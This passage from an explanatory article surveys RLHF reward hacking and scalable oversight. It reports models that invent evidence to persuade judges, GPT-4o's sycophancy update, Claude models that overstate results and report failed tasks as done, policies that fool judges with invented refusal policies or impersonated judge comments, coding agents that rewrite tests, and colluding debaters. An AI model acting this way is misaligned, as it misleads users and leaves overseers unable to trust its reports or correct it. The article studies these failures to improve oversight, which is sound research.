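Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' correctness barely improved. The judges had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after training and used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, and its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, correctness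 improved and the models misled judges much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, not reinforcement learning in general.

Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The training software cut the stories so short that about 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question, according to checks by GPT-4o. The reward models never received the stories. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness. In a re-run of the experiment, the trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

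The researchers then retrained with the general reward model and gave both the reward model and the policy the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

However, this doesn't show that the missing text caused the original result. When the researchers withheld the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The new model or prompts may have removed the reward hacking. The researchers retrained in only one of the three settings and ran no human study, so they did not measure whether the remaining wrong answers misled people. In the programming experiment, they found milder flaws, such as cut-off problem descriptions in roughly a third of cases, and said they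 would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they had neither explicitly rewarded deception nor trained the models on examples of it.

The reply is a reasonable defence of withholding most of the story from the reward model, since the argument is about evaluators who can't check everything, but it does not justify withholding it from the policy. Critics worry about systems that could do the task well but get more reward for appearing to. Testing that would require giving the full story to the policy but not to the reward model, whereas the original experiment withheld information from both and the repaired one gave it to both. The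 programming result is therefore better evidence that optimization finds outputs that fool people, although it comes from a small model, ten judges and a reward that only imitated human approval. Neither team varied how capable the judges were, so the results provide little evidence about what happens as systems become more capable than their evaluators.

### Is RLHF too weak to matter?

Some defenders argue that RLHF only lightly adjusts a model whose abilities and habits come from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. If so, RLHF may involve too little optimization for the model to learn subtle ways of misleading people.

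However, a light adjustment is enough if the model already produces misleading outputs some of the time. Choosing the most convincing of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 by the best-of-n formula. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the question-answering models invented evidence even before RLHF, and training made the invented evidence more persuasive.

The defence has also weakened over time. Since about 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason and carry out long tasks. Much of this training rewards results that a program can check, so it is not RLHF and does not depend on anyone's approval. But where no program can check the result, a person or another model has to grade it, and the grader's mistakes become part of the reward.

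### Deployed systems

The clearest case in a widely used product involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

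This was optimization for human approval, but it differed from standard RLHF because users were rating replies to their own messages, and OpenAI's existing reward had apparently been limiting the flattery. The episode gives some support to both sides of the dispute about hidden problems. OpenAI's pre-release tests and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The problem became obvious within days of the update's public release.

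Problems can last longer in work that is hard to check. In April 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published one researcher's account of using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often oversold their results, left out parts of a task without mentioning it, and cheated. In a case closely resembling the example of Lang and colleagues, a model ran a script to set up new machines, got error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. When the researcher asked directly whether a task was complete, the models typically admitted that it wasn't.

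These are one user's impressions from work that pushed the models to their limits, and the author says it is often unclear whether the cause was misalignment or lack of ability. The author tentatively blames reinforcement learning with poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. That matches the mechanism critics describe, but the post does not name RLHF as the cause, and the graders could have been people, programs or other models. The author gave a 70% chance that these particular behaviours would become much rarer within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the work.

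## Scalable oversight: can evaluators be helped enough?

The argument that RLHF rewards looking good depends on evaluators getting no better at judging. Scalable oversight is meant to improve their judgement by having AI systems help with work they could not judge well unaided. Evaluators still judge the outputs, and the policy still trains on their judgements. Many critics and defenders of RLHF agree that evaluators will need this help to judge very capable systems, but they disagree about whether it can be good enough.

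Defenders who regard RLHF as a first step did not expect its simple forms to be enough. In their view, the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train the system to take highly rated actions. They think simple versions may not work, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system could act against its developers too quickly for them to respond. But more ambitious methods use the same techniques for learning from expensive judgements, so someone had to build the basic version first. They add that most arguments against the approach apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond.

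OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on aligning systems much smarter than people. It stated that people could not reliably supervise such systems, and so "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI's *The research problem* gives the example of a future system that proposes a million lines of complicated code in its own programming language. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to continue the alignment work.

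### How the proposals work

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge. The assistants then help people judge harder tasks, and those judgements train the next, more capable assistants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a series of increasingly capable reward models that help train increasingly powerful systems.

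AI-written critiques are the simplest form of such help. A model reads an output and lists possible flaws, and the evaluator decides which are real.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other attacks it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

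All three methods target evaluator error but do not address reward-model error. A team that trains a reward model on assisted judgements must still keep that model accurate as the policy changes.

Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the evaluator as it is. Developers train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and rely on it to learn what the supervisor meant, even on problems that the supervisor got wrong. In effect, they hope the reward model will make an error that cancels the evaluator's. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported that a GPT-2-level supervisor could bring GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance. The method is most promising when the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, because if evaluators consistently favour one kind of bad output, a strong model can learn that preference too.

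### When checking is harder than producing

Critiques, debate and recursive reward modelling share the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm once pointed out than to find.

Debate extends this to arguments too long for the judge to read. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds are enough for an argument of a thousand steps. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems the judge could not solve alone.

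The premise fails when a dishonest debater can hide the flaw. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes how a debater could break a simple claim about arithmetic into smaller claims about prime numbers or discrete logarithms. One of these is false, but finding it may take more computation than answering the original question. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A newer form of debate tries to avoid it by having the opponent assign a probability to every smaller claim, so that the opponent need not locate the flaw. Guan and Hou trained language models to play this version on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the probability estimates or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, but their models had only a billion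 parameters and may have been too weak for the task.

Judges can also go wrong on easy problems if a plausible answer sways them. When researchers trained a small model on its own judgements of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the share it approved rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at 20%. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before considering the policy's. This method relies on the judge being able to solve the problem, so it helps little when only the policy can.

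### Do evaluators judge better with help?

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a planted flaw that was hard to detect. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model. They found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it. They did not appear to be accepting bad criticisms, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms valid with help (71%) as without (73%).

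In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code from realistic programming tasks. It caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent around fifty minutes on each review. The team also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed that it was serious in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much critiques help reviewers, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

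CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Contractors working with it were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims than it did, but more than contractors working unaided. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements. They note that critic models may remove some human biases while introducing consistent new ones, which could make RLHF worse.

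*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest early evidence for debate. Judges answered two-choice questions about stories that they could not read but the debaters could. The table gives the judges' accuracy with no help, with one adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and with two debaters.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
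|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then selected arguments for persuasiveness. More persuasive arguments made a model judge less accurate when they came from a single adviser, as critics of RLHF would predict, but more accurate when they came from two debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same contrast after training. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters but no more accurate with trained single advisers.

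Part of the benefit came from information the judges lacked. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage by using programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to accept the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge checks its claims.

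### Training a policy against a better judge

Even an accurate assisted judge is still a proxy, so in principle a policy can overoptimize it like any other reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that reason at length before giving a score. A 120-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge and supplied the training data for smaller judges. After training, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge only slightly more than those that did not. Yet policies trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, while policies trained against the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar overoptimization.

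The policies had found a way to fool the gold judge as well. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter policy that learned this trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. The training still counted as successful by the usual test, because the gold score never fell and experiments of this kind treat the gold judge as infallible.

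*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of an assisted judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a policy on competition mathematics with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the policy also learned to play a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and earned one minus the solver's reward. The team used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

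The baseline policy soon learned to exploit the judge. It declared problems flawed, adopted an authoritative tone and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Debate's stability matters more than its two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without known answers developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

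Two simpler changes to the baseline made it worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, as RLHF does, sped up reward hacking, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards learned from the judge carried over to new problems more easily than rewards learned from correct answers. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts could damage a policy's behaviour well beyond those prompts.

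Debate worked only after the team restrained the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote at length, won almost every debate and caused accuracy to collapse. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations, although adding a rebuttal still improved accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think a policy will usually learn to hack the judge in debate unless developers restrict the players.

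Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that the critic also exploited the judge. In one version, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. A judge that is too harsh on average can still train the solver well if it remains more likely to accept better solutions. The team reports these results for a single random seed.

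It is unclear how much the critic must adapt to the policy. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n sampling instead of training. On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques added no clear benefit. However, the main experiments used only 28 questions, and the study optimized far less than a full training run would, so a fixed critic could still fail under stronger optimization.

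### Can the assistants be trusted?

Scalable oversight also faces a bootstrapping problem, because evaluators need trustworthy AI to help them train trustworthy AI. For example, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' ratings of its critiques. This could have rewarded critiques that merely sounded perceptive. The researchers reduced the risk by planting bugs, so that the contractors knew what a good critique should mention, but nobody can plant realistic flaws of a kind that people don't yet understand.

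A capable assistant might also withhold what it knows. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often recognise a poor answer without explaining what was wrong with it, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The cause was probably a lack of skill, but a misaligned assistant could stay silent deliberately, and two misaligned debaters could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, acknowledge that debate works only if both sides try to win. They propose starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude and using debate to keep them that way.

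Defenders reply that evaluators need only enough help to keep up with the policy. People don't have to supervise a vastly superior system directly if they can align the next generation, which can then help with the one after it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current systems to supply the rewards for their successors, while people set the rules of debate and audit the results. The summarization experiments of Saunders and colleagues offer some evidence that help can keep up. Larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster.

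Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a contest between a guard and a stronger opponent, with skill measured in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. The guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400))

A chain succeeds only if the guard wins at every step. For example, suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first guard, but the game gives guards a 400-point advantage. Splitting the gap into equal steps gives these results:

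| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but all of them have to, so adding steps eventually lowers the overall chance of success. Without the guard's advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

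Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and used the results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These games are crude models of real oversight, and developers could retry or add other safeguards after a failure. Still, the estimates show that keeping pace is a demanding condition and that meeting it depends heavily on the task.

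The size of the judge may also limit this approach. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), which describes a method that trains a judge alongside the policy, reports that some tasks required a judge substantially larger than the policy to match training on checkable answers. A developer cannot meet that requirement when the policy is its largest model, although better training might reduce the size needed.

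### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with a program. An answer checker compares a result with the known solution, a test suite runs the code, and a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. Persuasive writing does not affect these checks, and the program need not be as capable as the policy. Lean can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have found, so this kind of reward suits superhuman mathematics.

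The reward still reflects only what the program checks. An answer checker rewards a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, and a proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Test suites leave more room for error because code can pass every test and fail on other inputs, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. More thorough tests help. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems to which other researchers had added test cases, because the original tests accepted too many wrong solutions.

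A policy can also tamper with the check, as when a coding agent rewrites its tests. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that if training rewards this often enough, the agent may learn more generally to disregard what users want.

Few tasks allow a complete automatic check. No program can fully assess a summary of a long document, a choice between competing values or the direction of an open-ended research project. Even in programming, passing the tests doesn't guarantee the maintainable code that users want.
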